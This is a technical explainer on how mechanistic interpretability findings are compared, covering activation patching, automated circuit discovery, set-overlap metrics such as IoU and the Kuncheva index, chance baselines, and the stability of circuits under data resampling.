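# Similarity metrics for comparing mechanistic interpretability findings

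## What interpretability methods find, and what it means to find it again

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. A typical finding is that some part of the network does a particular job, for example that a handful of units copy a name from earlier in the sentence. When a second analysis of the same behaviour produces another finding, researchers want to know whether it confirms the first. They often use a similarity metric, a number that scores how alike the two findings are. But findings can be alike in several ways, and any one metric measures only some of them. The field has no agreed procedure for deciding whether one finding confirms another. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts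 of the same mechanism, and a third that concluded both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

### Components, edges and four kinds of finding

Most of the findings discussed here concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Two kinds of component update these vectors. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks process each position separately through a layer of neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and treats it as a shared communication channel. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its output to it. The stream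 at any point is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier components have added. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score (a logit) for each possible next token.

Since the stream is a sum, any component's output can reach any later component directly. Each such connection is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a subset of components or edges that a researcher claims carries out a given task.

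The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, and they interpret it as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Duplicate token heads detect the second "John", S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

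Besides circuits, researchers report sets of neurons in the MLP blocks, directions in a layer's activations, and subspaces. A direction is a fixed pattern across many dimensions, and a subspace contains all combinations of a few directions. A sparse autoencoder feature is also a direction, but a separate small network learns it from the activations without labels.

### Activation patching

Evidence that a component matters for a task usually comes from activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs of the model, which look like this on the IOI sentence:

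1. Clean run. The researcher feeds in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and stores the activation of every component. The model favours "Mary".
2. Corrupted run. The second "John" becomes "Mary", so the sentence now ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the model favours "John".
3. Patched run. The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the value from the clean run and lets all later components recompute.

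The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", rescaled so that 0 means the patch left this difference unchanged and 1 means it fully restored the difference from the clean run. Suppose the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.75 in the patched run. Patching the head recovers 1.75 of the 7 points lost, so the head scores 0.25.

Patching detects only the components that handle the difference between the two sentences. A head that indicates only that some name should come next does the same job in both, so it scores near zero however important it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists corruptions of the IOI sentence and what each one traces. The choice of corruption matters because swapping two names isolates something narrower than replacing all of them.

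The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean values into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that passes on a signal only if A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone brings the answer back and corrupting A alone does nothing. Researchers who patch in opposite directions can therefore report different lists of components for the same network. Wang and colleagues found an example of the second case in "backup" name mover heads, which take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled.

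Ablation is similar to patching but cruder. It replaces an activation with zero, with its average over some dataset, or with its value on another input. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. Researchers also use ablation to measure faithfulness, the main test of a finished circuit. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check how closely the network keeps its original behaviour on the task.

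### What the automated methods return

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which automates the slow work of testing tens of thousands of edges one by one. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces each edge's activation with the corrupted value and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. It returns the set of edges that remain. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

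Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) calculates it by multiplying the change in an edge's activation between the two prompts by the slope of the task score at the clean prompt. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the method returns the top k edges. The estimate is rough, and on a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Hanna and colleagues refined the method into EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs so that an edge can still be detected when the slope is near zero at the clean input. EAP-IG also returns a scored list of edges, from which the researcher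 selects a circuit.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), starts with a small algorithm that the researcher writes down, with named intermediate variables. Gradient descent then looks for a rotation of a layer's activations in which a few of the new coordinates act like one of those variables. To test the match, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which inserts the coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS returns a subspace for each variable and the share of these swaps that came out as predicted.

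Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without specifying a task or an algorithm. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs a layer's activations as sums of a few of them. For any input, it gives the active features and how strongly each is active. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat as separate questions whether a feature means what its label suggests and whether the model uses it.

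### Five things called replication

The narrowest replication is a rerun of the same analysis on the same model with the same prompts. EAP is deterministic once its inputs are fixed, so a rerun that returned a different circuit would suggest a bug. SAEs and DAS start training from random values, so two correct runs can produce different results.

Drawing new data means sampling fresh prompts while keeping the model, method and settings the same. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this for the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. In the main sample of 300 prompts, the model failed 93.3% of the time when the object changing hands was "the keys", and 7.5% of the time otherwise. Out of 24,576 SAE features, the one that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys". Across five random seeds, the failure rate on the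 keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but that feature ranked first in only one of the five. Zeroing it did not restore the model's accuracy either. Five samples are few, but they are enough to show that a behaviour can replicate even when the feature that seemed to explain it does not.

Findings can also depend on settings that a researcher must choose from several defensible options. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI with two kinds of corruption, judging importance by the change in the answer's probability. When they swapped the repeated name, one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads stood out. When they instead added random noise to the name's embedding, only two S-inhibition heads and no name movers stood out. All of these heads belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so neither list is exactly wrong, but they miss different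 sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda prefer the swap because noise may push the model into states it never normally enters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish sensitivity to resampled data from sensitivity to settings, and found that circuits changed substantially under both.

A fourth exercise applies a different method to the same model, such as ACDC where the first team used EAP. Agreement is stronger evidence the less the two methods have in common. ACDC performs the patching that EAP approximates, so a badly chosen corrupted prompt could cause the same error in both. Circuits that people assembled by hand are an imperfect standard for comparison too, as Syed and colleagues concede about their benchmark.

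Finally, a researcher can study another model, which may differ only in its random seed or also in size, training data and architecture. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same work in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Trott instead searched for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with nine seeds per size. These heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, but their location varied considerably more across models.

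These exercises depend on one another. If changing only the prompts replaces a third of the edges in a circuit, a one-third difference between two models' circuits is no evidence that the models differ.

### Four levels of sameness

Anyone claiming a replication also has to say what came out the same. Two findings may involve the same heads, edges or neurons. They may involve the same representation, meaning that the inputs are arranged relative to one another in the same way, wherever in the network this happens. They may have the same causal role, so that intervening on either changes the output in the same way. Or they may involve the same algorithm, meaning the same sequence of steps, whichever components carry it out.

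*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) makes a similar distinction between circuits, representations and interpretations, and gives a clear example of the last. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A model can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or it can look for duplicates, since a list of ten with no duplicates must contain them all. Sun and Toneva built 600 transformers, 100 for each of six such procedures. All of them were more than 96% accurate, so high accuracy doesn't show which procedure a model uses. Models that share a procedure still differ in architecture and weights. Even a perfect match of parts doesn't establish the algorithm, because several explanations can pass the same tests equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability.

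A network small enough to check by hand shows the levels coming apart. Geiger and colleagues use one with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. Its output is positive only when both inputs are 1. The first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, which gives

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,  output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

Now build a second network that leaves out the rotation and makes up for it in the output weights:

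h₁ = x₁,  h₂ = x₂,  output = 1.28h₁ + 0.60h₂ − 1.8.

The two networks produce the same output on every input. In the first network, the first input lies along a direction 20 degrees from neuron 1's axis, so both neurons carry part of it. In the second, neuron 1 alone carries it. Comparing the networks by their parts therefore shows a disagreement, with {1, 2} for the first network and {1} for the second.

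The two findings agree completely in causal role and in algorithm when stated as directions, although patching single neurons seems to confirm that they disagree. In the single-neuron test, we run each network on (0, 1) but replace neuron 1's value with its value from a run on (1, 1). If neuron 1 holds the first input, the output should turn positive. It does in the second network, but in the first it stays negative, at 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. When we patch along the rotated direction instead, the first network's output also turns positive.

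### What a metric ignores

Whether the two small networks share a representation depends on whether a rotation counts as a difference. Choosing a metric decides that in advance. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call a metric invariant to a class of changes if applying any of them to either representation leaves the score unaltered. They list six classes that researchers commonly want a metric to ignore:

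| Change to a layer's activations | What it preserves between inputs |
|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Distances and angles |
| Rotating or reflecting the whole space | Distances and angles |
| Multiplying everything by one positive factor | Angles |
| Adding the same vector to every activation | Distances |
| Any invertible linear map | In general, neither |
| An invertible linear map plus a constant vector | In general, neither |

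A metric that ignores rotation gives the two small networks a perfect score, but one that compares them neuron by neuron does not. Circuit metrics have their own invariances. The share of heads that two circuits have in common doesn't depend on how much each head contributes or what it computes, but it can drop sharply if someone renumbers the heads of one model.

The changes a metric should ignore depend on the object being compared. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not alter the model's behaviour. Differences in the stream's orientation between two models are therefore arbitrary. In an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so renumbering the neurons does not change the computation, but rotating them generally does.

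Some researchers would go further and ignore every invertible linear map, since the next layer could always undo one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring rotations but not all invertible linear maps, because with the usual random starting weights, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged, while an arbitrary linear map does not. Klabunde and colleagues also note that when a layer has more dimensions than there are test inputs, a metric that ignores all invertible linear maps treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so on 500 prompts such a metric could give a perfect similarity score to the trained model and a randomly initialised copy of it.

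## Overlap between circuits and neuron sets

The most direct way to compare two circuits is to list their parts and count how many appear on both lists. Researchers do this with heads, edges, neurons and SAE features. The count addresses only the first level of sameness, whether two findings involve the same parts. The resulting score depends heavily on how large the sets are, what counts as a part, and which formula is applied to the count.

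### Formulas and their assumptions

Suppose an automated method searches GPT-2 small for the IOI circuit and returns 40 attention heads, of which 20 are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. The common measures give quite different scores for this one result:

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IoU (Jaccard index) | shared heads ÷ heads in either circuit | 20/46 = 0.43 |
| Dice coefficient | 2 × shared heads ÷ sum of the two sizes | 40/66 = 0.61 |
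| Containment of the reference in the new circuit (recall) | shared heads ÷ size of the reference | 20/26 = 0.77 |
| Containment of the new circuit in the reference (precision) | shared heads ÷ size of the new circuit | 20/40 = 0.50 |

IoU and Dice treat the two circuits symmetrically. Because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), they always rank pairs of circuits in the same order, but Dice is higher unless the circuits are identical or disjoint. Containment depends on which circuit is measured against the other. When one circuit is treated as the correct reference, the two directions are called recall and precision. High recall with low precision means that the method found most of the reference circuit but also included many components outside it.

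For ranked lists, researchers often use top-n overlap, the share of the n highest-ranked items that appear on both lists. Because both sets have n members, this equals Dice, precision and recall, but not IoU. Two top-10 lists with eight items in common have a top-n overlap of 0.8 and an IoU of 8/12, or 0.67. A reported "80% overlap" is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

All these scores assume that a part has the same name in both findings. This is true for two analyses of one model, and usually for a model and its fine-tuned version. It isn't true for separately trained models, so researchers must first match their parts.

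Set-overlap metrics such as IoU give every part equal weight. Suppose two four-edge circuits share one edge with an importance score of 9 in both, and each has three other edges that score 0.5. Their IoU is 1/7, or 0.14, although the shared edge accounts for most of each circuit's total importance. A weighted IoU adds up the smaller of the two scores for each edge and divides by the sum of the larger ones, counting an absent edge as zero. In this example, it is 9/12, or 0.75. The weighted IoU depends on the importance scores, which are often noisy.

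Finally, a scored list of edges or neurons needs a sensible cut-off, because the overlap can depend heavily on where the list is cut. Suppose one method ranks six neurons a, b, c, d, e, f and another ranks them b, a, d, c, f, e. The overlap is 0 for the top 1, 1 for the top 2, 0.67 for the top 3 and 1 again for the top 4. Reporting several cut-offs reduces the risk of being misled by any single one. A rank correlation over the whole list avoids the choice of cut-off, but in a large network thousands of unimportant parts can dominate it.

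Different ways of ranking neurons can pick different sets. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ranked the channels of ResNet-101, an image classifier, separately for each of 100 image classes. (A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image.) One ranking used each channel's relevance to the output, and the other used its average activation. They then switched off all but the top-ranked channels and tested the network on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Both rankings did best when they kept 40% of the channels in each layer, but accuracy was 60% with the relevance ranking and 20% with the activation ranking, so the two sets can't be the same. The rankings were compared by accuracy and circuit size, which doesn't show how much the sets overlap. Even two random selections of 40% of the channels would have an IoU of 0.25.

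### Size and chance

IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one, the IoU is 0.1 and the containment of the small circuit in the large one is 1. This would be good evidence that the analysis that found the larger circuit recovered the smaller one, but poor evidence that the two analyses agree on what the circuit is.

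Méloux and colleagues ran several variants of EAP on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. One variant returned 7 edges and another returned 448, and the IoU of the two circuits was 0.016. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one, and the low IoU comes entirely from their difference in size.

Small circuits have a different problem, which is that their scores change in large steps. Two six-edge circuits have an IoU of 1 if they share all six edges, 0.71 (5/7) if they share five, 0.50 if they share four, and 0.33 if they share three.

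The IoU expected by chance also depends on circuit size. If two circuits of k edges are each drawn at random from a network with E edges, each edge in the first has a k/E chance of being in the second. The circuits therefore share about k²/E edges and have an IoU of about k/(2E − k). Two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, would share about 1.2 edges and have an IoU of 0.003. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would share about 4.7 heads and have an IoU of 0.10. If two random sets each contain 70% of a network's channels, the expected IoU is 0.54. An IoU of 0.5 is therefore strong agreement for the 200-edge circuits but slightly worse than chance for the channel sets.

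The hypergeometric test turns this into a probability. If circuits of a and b edges were random selections, the probability that they would share at least s edges is

P(X ≥ s) = Σ C(a, i) · C(E − a, b − i) / C(E, b), summed over i from s upwards,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, five shared edges already give a probability of about 0.008. By the usual standards that is a significant result, and yet 195 of the 200 edges differ. The test can show that two circuits are not unrelated, but it does not measure how similar they are.

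For that, the literature on feature selection (choosing a few useful input variables for a statistical model) offers scores that correct for chance. Ludmila Kuncheva proposed one in 2007 for two sets of equal size:

Kuncheva index = (share in common − k/E) / (1 − k/E).

Identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. The two 200-edge circuits that share five edges score 0.019, which describes their overlap better than the p-value does.

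Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown extended the idea in 2018 to any number of sets, which need not be the same size. Their index uses how often each edge appears. If an edge belongs to a fraction p of M circuits, its variance is s² = p(1 − p) · M/(M − 1), and

stability = 1 − (sum of s² over all edges) / (k̄ · (1 − k̄/E)),

where k̄ is the average circuit size. An edge that is always present or always absent adds nothing to the sum, and one that appears half the time adds the most. When all the circuits have the same size, the result equals the average Kuncheva index over all pairs.

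Beating chance is still a low bar, because no discovery method selects edges uniformly at random. A circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some edges score highly under almost any settings. Méloux and colleagues pooled 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small under many different settings for the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. The most frequent, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits. If two random 200-edge circuits were drawn only from those 464 edges, their expected IoU would be 0.27 instead of 0.003. Since all 330 circuits were for one task, that pool would be too strict a baseline for judging agreement on the same task. But the chance level depends heavily on which edges we treat as eligible. A circuit for an unrelated task, found in the same model by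 the same method and cut to the same size, is a better baseline than random edges.

### Heads, edges and token positions

The same two circuits can overlap completely or not at all, depending on the unit of comparison. Suppose heads A and B are in an early layer and heads C and D are in a later one. One circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D, and another consists of A→D and B→C. The circuits contain the same four heads but share no edges, so their IoU is 1 over heads and 0 over edges.

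Even the number of edges is partly a convention. An attention head reads the residual stream through its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. The usual count for GPT-2 small is 32,491 edges, with connections to a head's queries, keys and values counted separately. Merging them would reduce the count to 11,611. If a component feeds a head's queries in one circuit and the same head's values in another, the two circuits would share that edge only after merging.

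Another choice is whether to score each token position separately. Most automated methods add up an edge's scores over all positions in the prompt before deciding whether to keep it. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that this can hide important edges, because an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero.

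To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. One ranking added absolute scores, which cannot cancel, and the other added signed scores over positions first. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings (an IoU of about 0.71). As a control, they kept the method fixed and changed the data, and the lists differed by only 3.9% (an IoU of about 0.92). The choice of method, which many papers would specify only in their code, thus changed the top 1% about four times as much as new data did. The gap was smaller for the top 10% of edges, at 12.1% against 2.3%.

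Haklay and colleagues treat an edge at one position as a different part from the same edge at another. On Greater-Than, this gave circuits that were about as faithful with far fewer edges. But it also makes overlap harder to define, because prompts differ in length and the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. They solve this by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject, so that "war" in one prompt lines up with "Black Plague" in another. Two teams that label the spans differently would not share the same named parts, even if they studied the same model.

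### Shared heads as evidence of reuse

In an influential early use of overlap, Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared one model's circuits for two tasks, IOI and Colored Objects, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In Colored Objects, the model reads a description of several objects and has to give the colour of one. They traced both circuits by patching and found that the circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. They concluded that the model mostly reuses one circuit for both tasks.

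The 78% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If it is the share of heads that two circuits of equal size have in common, their IoU is 0.64. If it is the IoU, each circuit shares 88% of its heads with the other. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. To their credit, they also examined what the heads attend to and how they affect the output.

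The larger problem is that the 78% overlap has no baseline. It is evidence of something specific to these two tasks only if other pairs of tasks overlap less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits of different tasks and found that they largely consist of the same MLP layers. Ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit.

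Shared MLP layers can inflate a score. GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain all 12 plus 10 attention heads, their IoU is 12/32, or 0.38, even if they have no heads in common. A researcher who expected unrelated circuits to score close to zero would probably interpret this score as partial reuse.

This undermines the assumption behind the inference, that different tasks normally use different parts and that a large overlap therefore needs a special explanation. Some parts may be needed for almost everything the model does. It doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues, whose 78% counts only attention heads. Reporting heads and MLP blocks separately, along with the overlap for several unrelated tasks, would help show whether a large overlap is specific to the tasks being compared or comes from parts that most tasks use.

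### How much circuits change with the prompts

Méloux and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of how much circuits vary when the task and model stay the same. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

They first studied single edges in GPT-2 small, which is small enough to patch every edge exactly, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, and their standard deviation was often larger than their mean. Averaging over a dataset removes only part of this noise, and a small change in an edge's average score can then move it across the cut-off, adding it to the circuit or removing it.

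To see how this affects whole circuits, they ran EAP-IG on many versions of each dataset and averaged the IoU over all pairs of resulting circuits. They made 100 versions by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out. Other versions were new datasets from the same generator or paraphrases of the original prompts. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

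| Change to the prompts | Mean IoU, all results | Mean IoU, the five model–task pairs tested in all three ways | Mean circuit error, all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The second column of IoU scores, calculated from the paper's detailed results, is the fairer comparison because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, for which the prompts were not paraphrased. GPT-2 small's perfect score of 1.00 on that task under bootstrapping is also rather uninformative, because its circuit had only one edge with the default settings.

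Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, which is odd because a bootstrap sample and a fresh sample of the same size should normally vary by similar amounts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording. That may be right, but the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the mean circuit error was 0.66 under bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets, so something other than the resampling probably differed between the two experiments. The bootstrap figure is still good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but the ordering of the three rows is weaker evidence about which kind of change matters most.

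Changing the method had even larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants on fixed data, scoring each circuit against the most central of the seven. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, the lowest IoU was 0.071. These circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and the lowest score came from circuits of six and nine edges that shared one. On Greater-Than, the lowest score was 0.086, from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, their IoU would have been only 0.36 (10/28). On subject–verb agreement, the configurations agreed much better, with scores of 0.53 or higher.

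The Llama circuits for IOI may differ from each other because they approximate the full model poorly, giving a different answer from it on more than two-thirds of the prompts. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-2 small, where one variant found a 20-edge circuit for IOI and another found a 5-edge circuit. The two circuits shared one edge, for an IoU of 0.04, yet their circuit errors were 0.11 and 0.10. Circuits can therefore perform similarly while sharing few edges. Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits with high overlap can differ in faithfulness.

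### A threshold for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the mean IoU over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight model–task pairs they bootstrapped, only the one with the single-edge circuit meets that threshold.

In a circuit as small as the six-edge example, one unstable edge can be enough to miss the threshold. Suppose five of the edges appear in every resample, and the sixth is edge X half the time and edge Y otherwise. Half of all pairs of resamples are then identical and the other half have an IoU of 0.71, so the mean is 0.86 and the circuit passes. If the sixth edge is different every time, every pair has an IoU of 0.71 and the circuit fails. The index of Nogueira and colleagues is 0.92 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, so both would pass a threshold of 0.8 on that index.

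Circuit size also matters when comparing individual pairs. Two circuits of equal size have an IoU above 0.8 only if they share more than eight-ninths of their edges. A 200-edge circuit can replace 22 edges and stay above 0.8, while a circuit with fewer than ten edges cannot replace any. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to defend across circuits of very different sizes. Reporting how often each edge appears would be more useful, because readers could then tell a circuit in which only one edge varies from one that changes throughout.

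Edge frequencies would also help explain why the IoU scores for GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values under resampling. Méloux and colleagues note that non-identifiability could produce these clusters, but they cannot rule out that a few borderline edges are the cause. For example, the circuit whose sixth edge alternates between X and Y has only one mechanism, yet its scores cluster at 0.71 and 1.

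In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) report edge frequencies for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They adapted ACDC to find the edges a model needs to recognise a class such as "zebra". Each corrupted input was the original photograph with the object removed and the gap filled in. They found 20 circuits for each class, each from a different sample of 128 images, and the circuits for a class had IoUs of 0.6 to 0.8 with one another. Pooled across classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

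Their comparison graph is coarser than the one for GPT-2 small. It merges the inputs of all the heads in a layer, which leaves roughly 2,000 edges in a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer. The scores are still far above chance, since two random circuits that each kept 10% of the edges would have an IoU of 0.05.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining variation as real redundancy, in which several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Their data suggest that sampling noise accounts for at least some of it, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128, and redundancy alone would not obviously produce that trend.

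Circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more than circuits for a corgi and a revolver, and the revolver circuit was closest to those for other guns. The repeated runs show how much the circuit for one class varies between samples of images, so a reader can judge whether the difference between two classes is larger than that variation.

### Making discovery more stable

If the choice of examples determines which borderline parts get in, one remedy is to leave those parts out. Anani and colleagues do this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

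1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the discovery method on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and count how often each part is selected.
3. Include a part if the share of runs that selected it exceeds a threshold τ, such as 95%. Exclude it if the share that left it out exceeds τ. Otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

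The procedure guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the decisions on parts that passed the threshold would be the same for any dataset within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, as in the main vision experiments, r is 1. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.90, as for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, r is 50. That is half of the 100 prompts in the dataset, but each run then uses only one prompt on average.

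The proof guarantees only that an included part would still win a majority of the votes after the edits, not that it would clear the 90% or 95% threshold again. A full rerun on the edited dataset could therefore abstain on some parts that the first run included.

The resulting circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues matched the perfect accuracy of plain EAP-IG with 58% fewer edges, and on Greater-Than with 75% fewer. For ResNet-101 on ordinary test images, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% while the share of channels in the circuit fell from 70% to 34%. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also beat the single-run baseline, but by less, so part of the improvement comes from the strict threshold and not just from averaging.

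They then rediscovered the vision circuits on altered or unusual images and measured the IoU with the originals. The certified circuits generally had the higher median IoU, except on a collection of images of objects outside the classifier's categories, where scores for both kinds of circuit varied widely. This comparison also has to account for circuit size, because two random sets that each keep 34% of the channels have an expected IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.54 for sets that keep 70%. If the certified circuits were also smaller in this test, as they were at peak accuracy, the raw scores understate their advantage.

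Anani and colleagues also report a mean IoU of 0.973 across 40 random seeds. This measures something different from the 0.56 of Méloux and colleagues, because the seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted at random, while the underlying dataset stayed the same. The circuits also differ greatly in size. The certified IOI circuit in GPT-2 small keeps 12.9% of the edges, or about 4,200, whereas the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the same model had between 5 and 21 edges.

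A stable circuit can still be wrong. A method that returned the same 100 edges for every dataset would have an IoU of 1 under any resampling. Certification protects against an unlucky choice of examples, but not against a badly chosen corruption or a flawed scoring method, which would affect all 1,000 runs in the same way.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use resampling more lightly, to filter edges before building the circuit. They computed EAP-IG scores on 10 resamples of the data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges scored positive in some resamples and negative in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt the answer. The filter keeps an edge only if a 95% confidence interval for its average score excludes zero. They calculate the interval by dividing the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of resamples, which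 makes it narrower than an ordinary bootstrap interval. With enough resamples, almost any edge whose average isn't exactly zero would pass.

Nikankin and colleagues measured how the filter affects faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, but not whether it makes circuits overlap more. The results were mixed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the filter improved a score that rewards finding the edges that help the model, from 2.93 to 3.19, but it more than doubled the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, from 0.041 to 0.097. On the same task in Gemma-2, a larger model from Google, it narrowed that gap from 0.056 to 0.035.

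## Agreement under ablation

Researchers test whether two circuits have the same causal role, regardless of which parts they consist of, by ablating parts of the network and measuring how the output changes. Measuring the overlap between the circuits cannot show this.

### Scoring a single circuit

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, usually with values from a corrupted prompt, and give what remains a task score, such as a difference in logits or in probabilities. These scores have different scales, so Hanna and colleagues normalise them:

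faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted prompts. A circuit that matches the full model gets 1, and a circuit that does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts gets 0. In their corrupted IOI prompts, a third name replaces the second "John", so the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.20 would have a faithfulness of 3.17/3.77, or 0.84.

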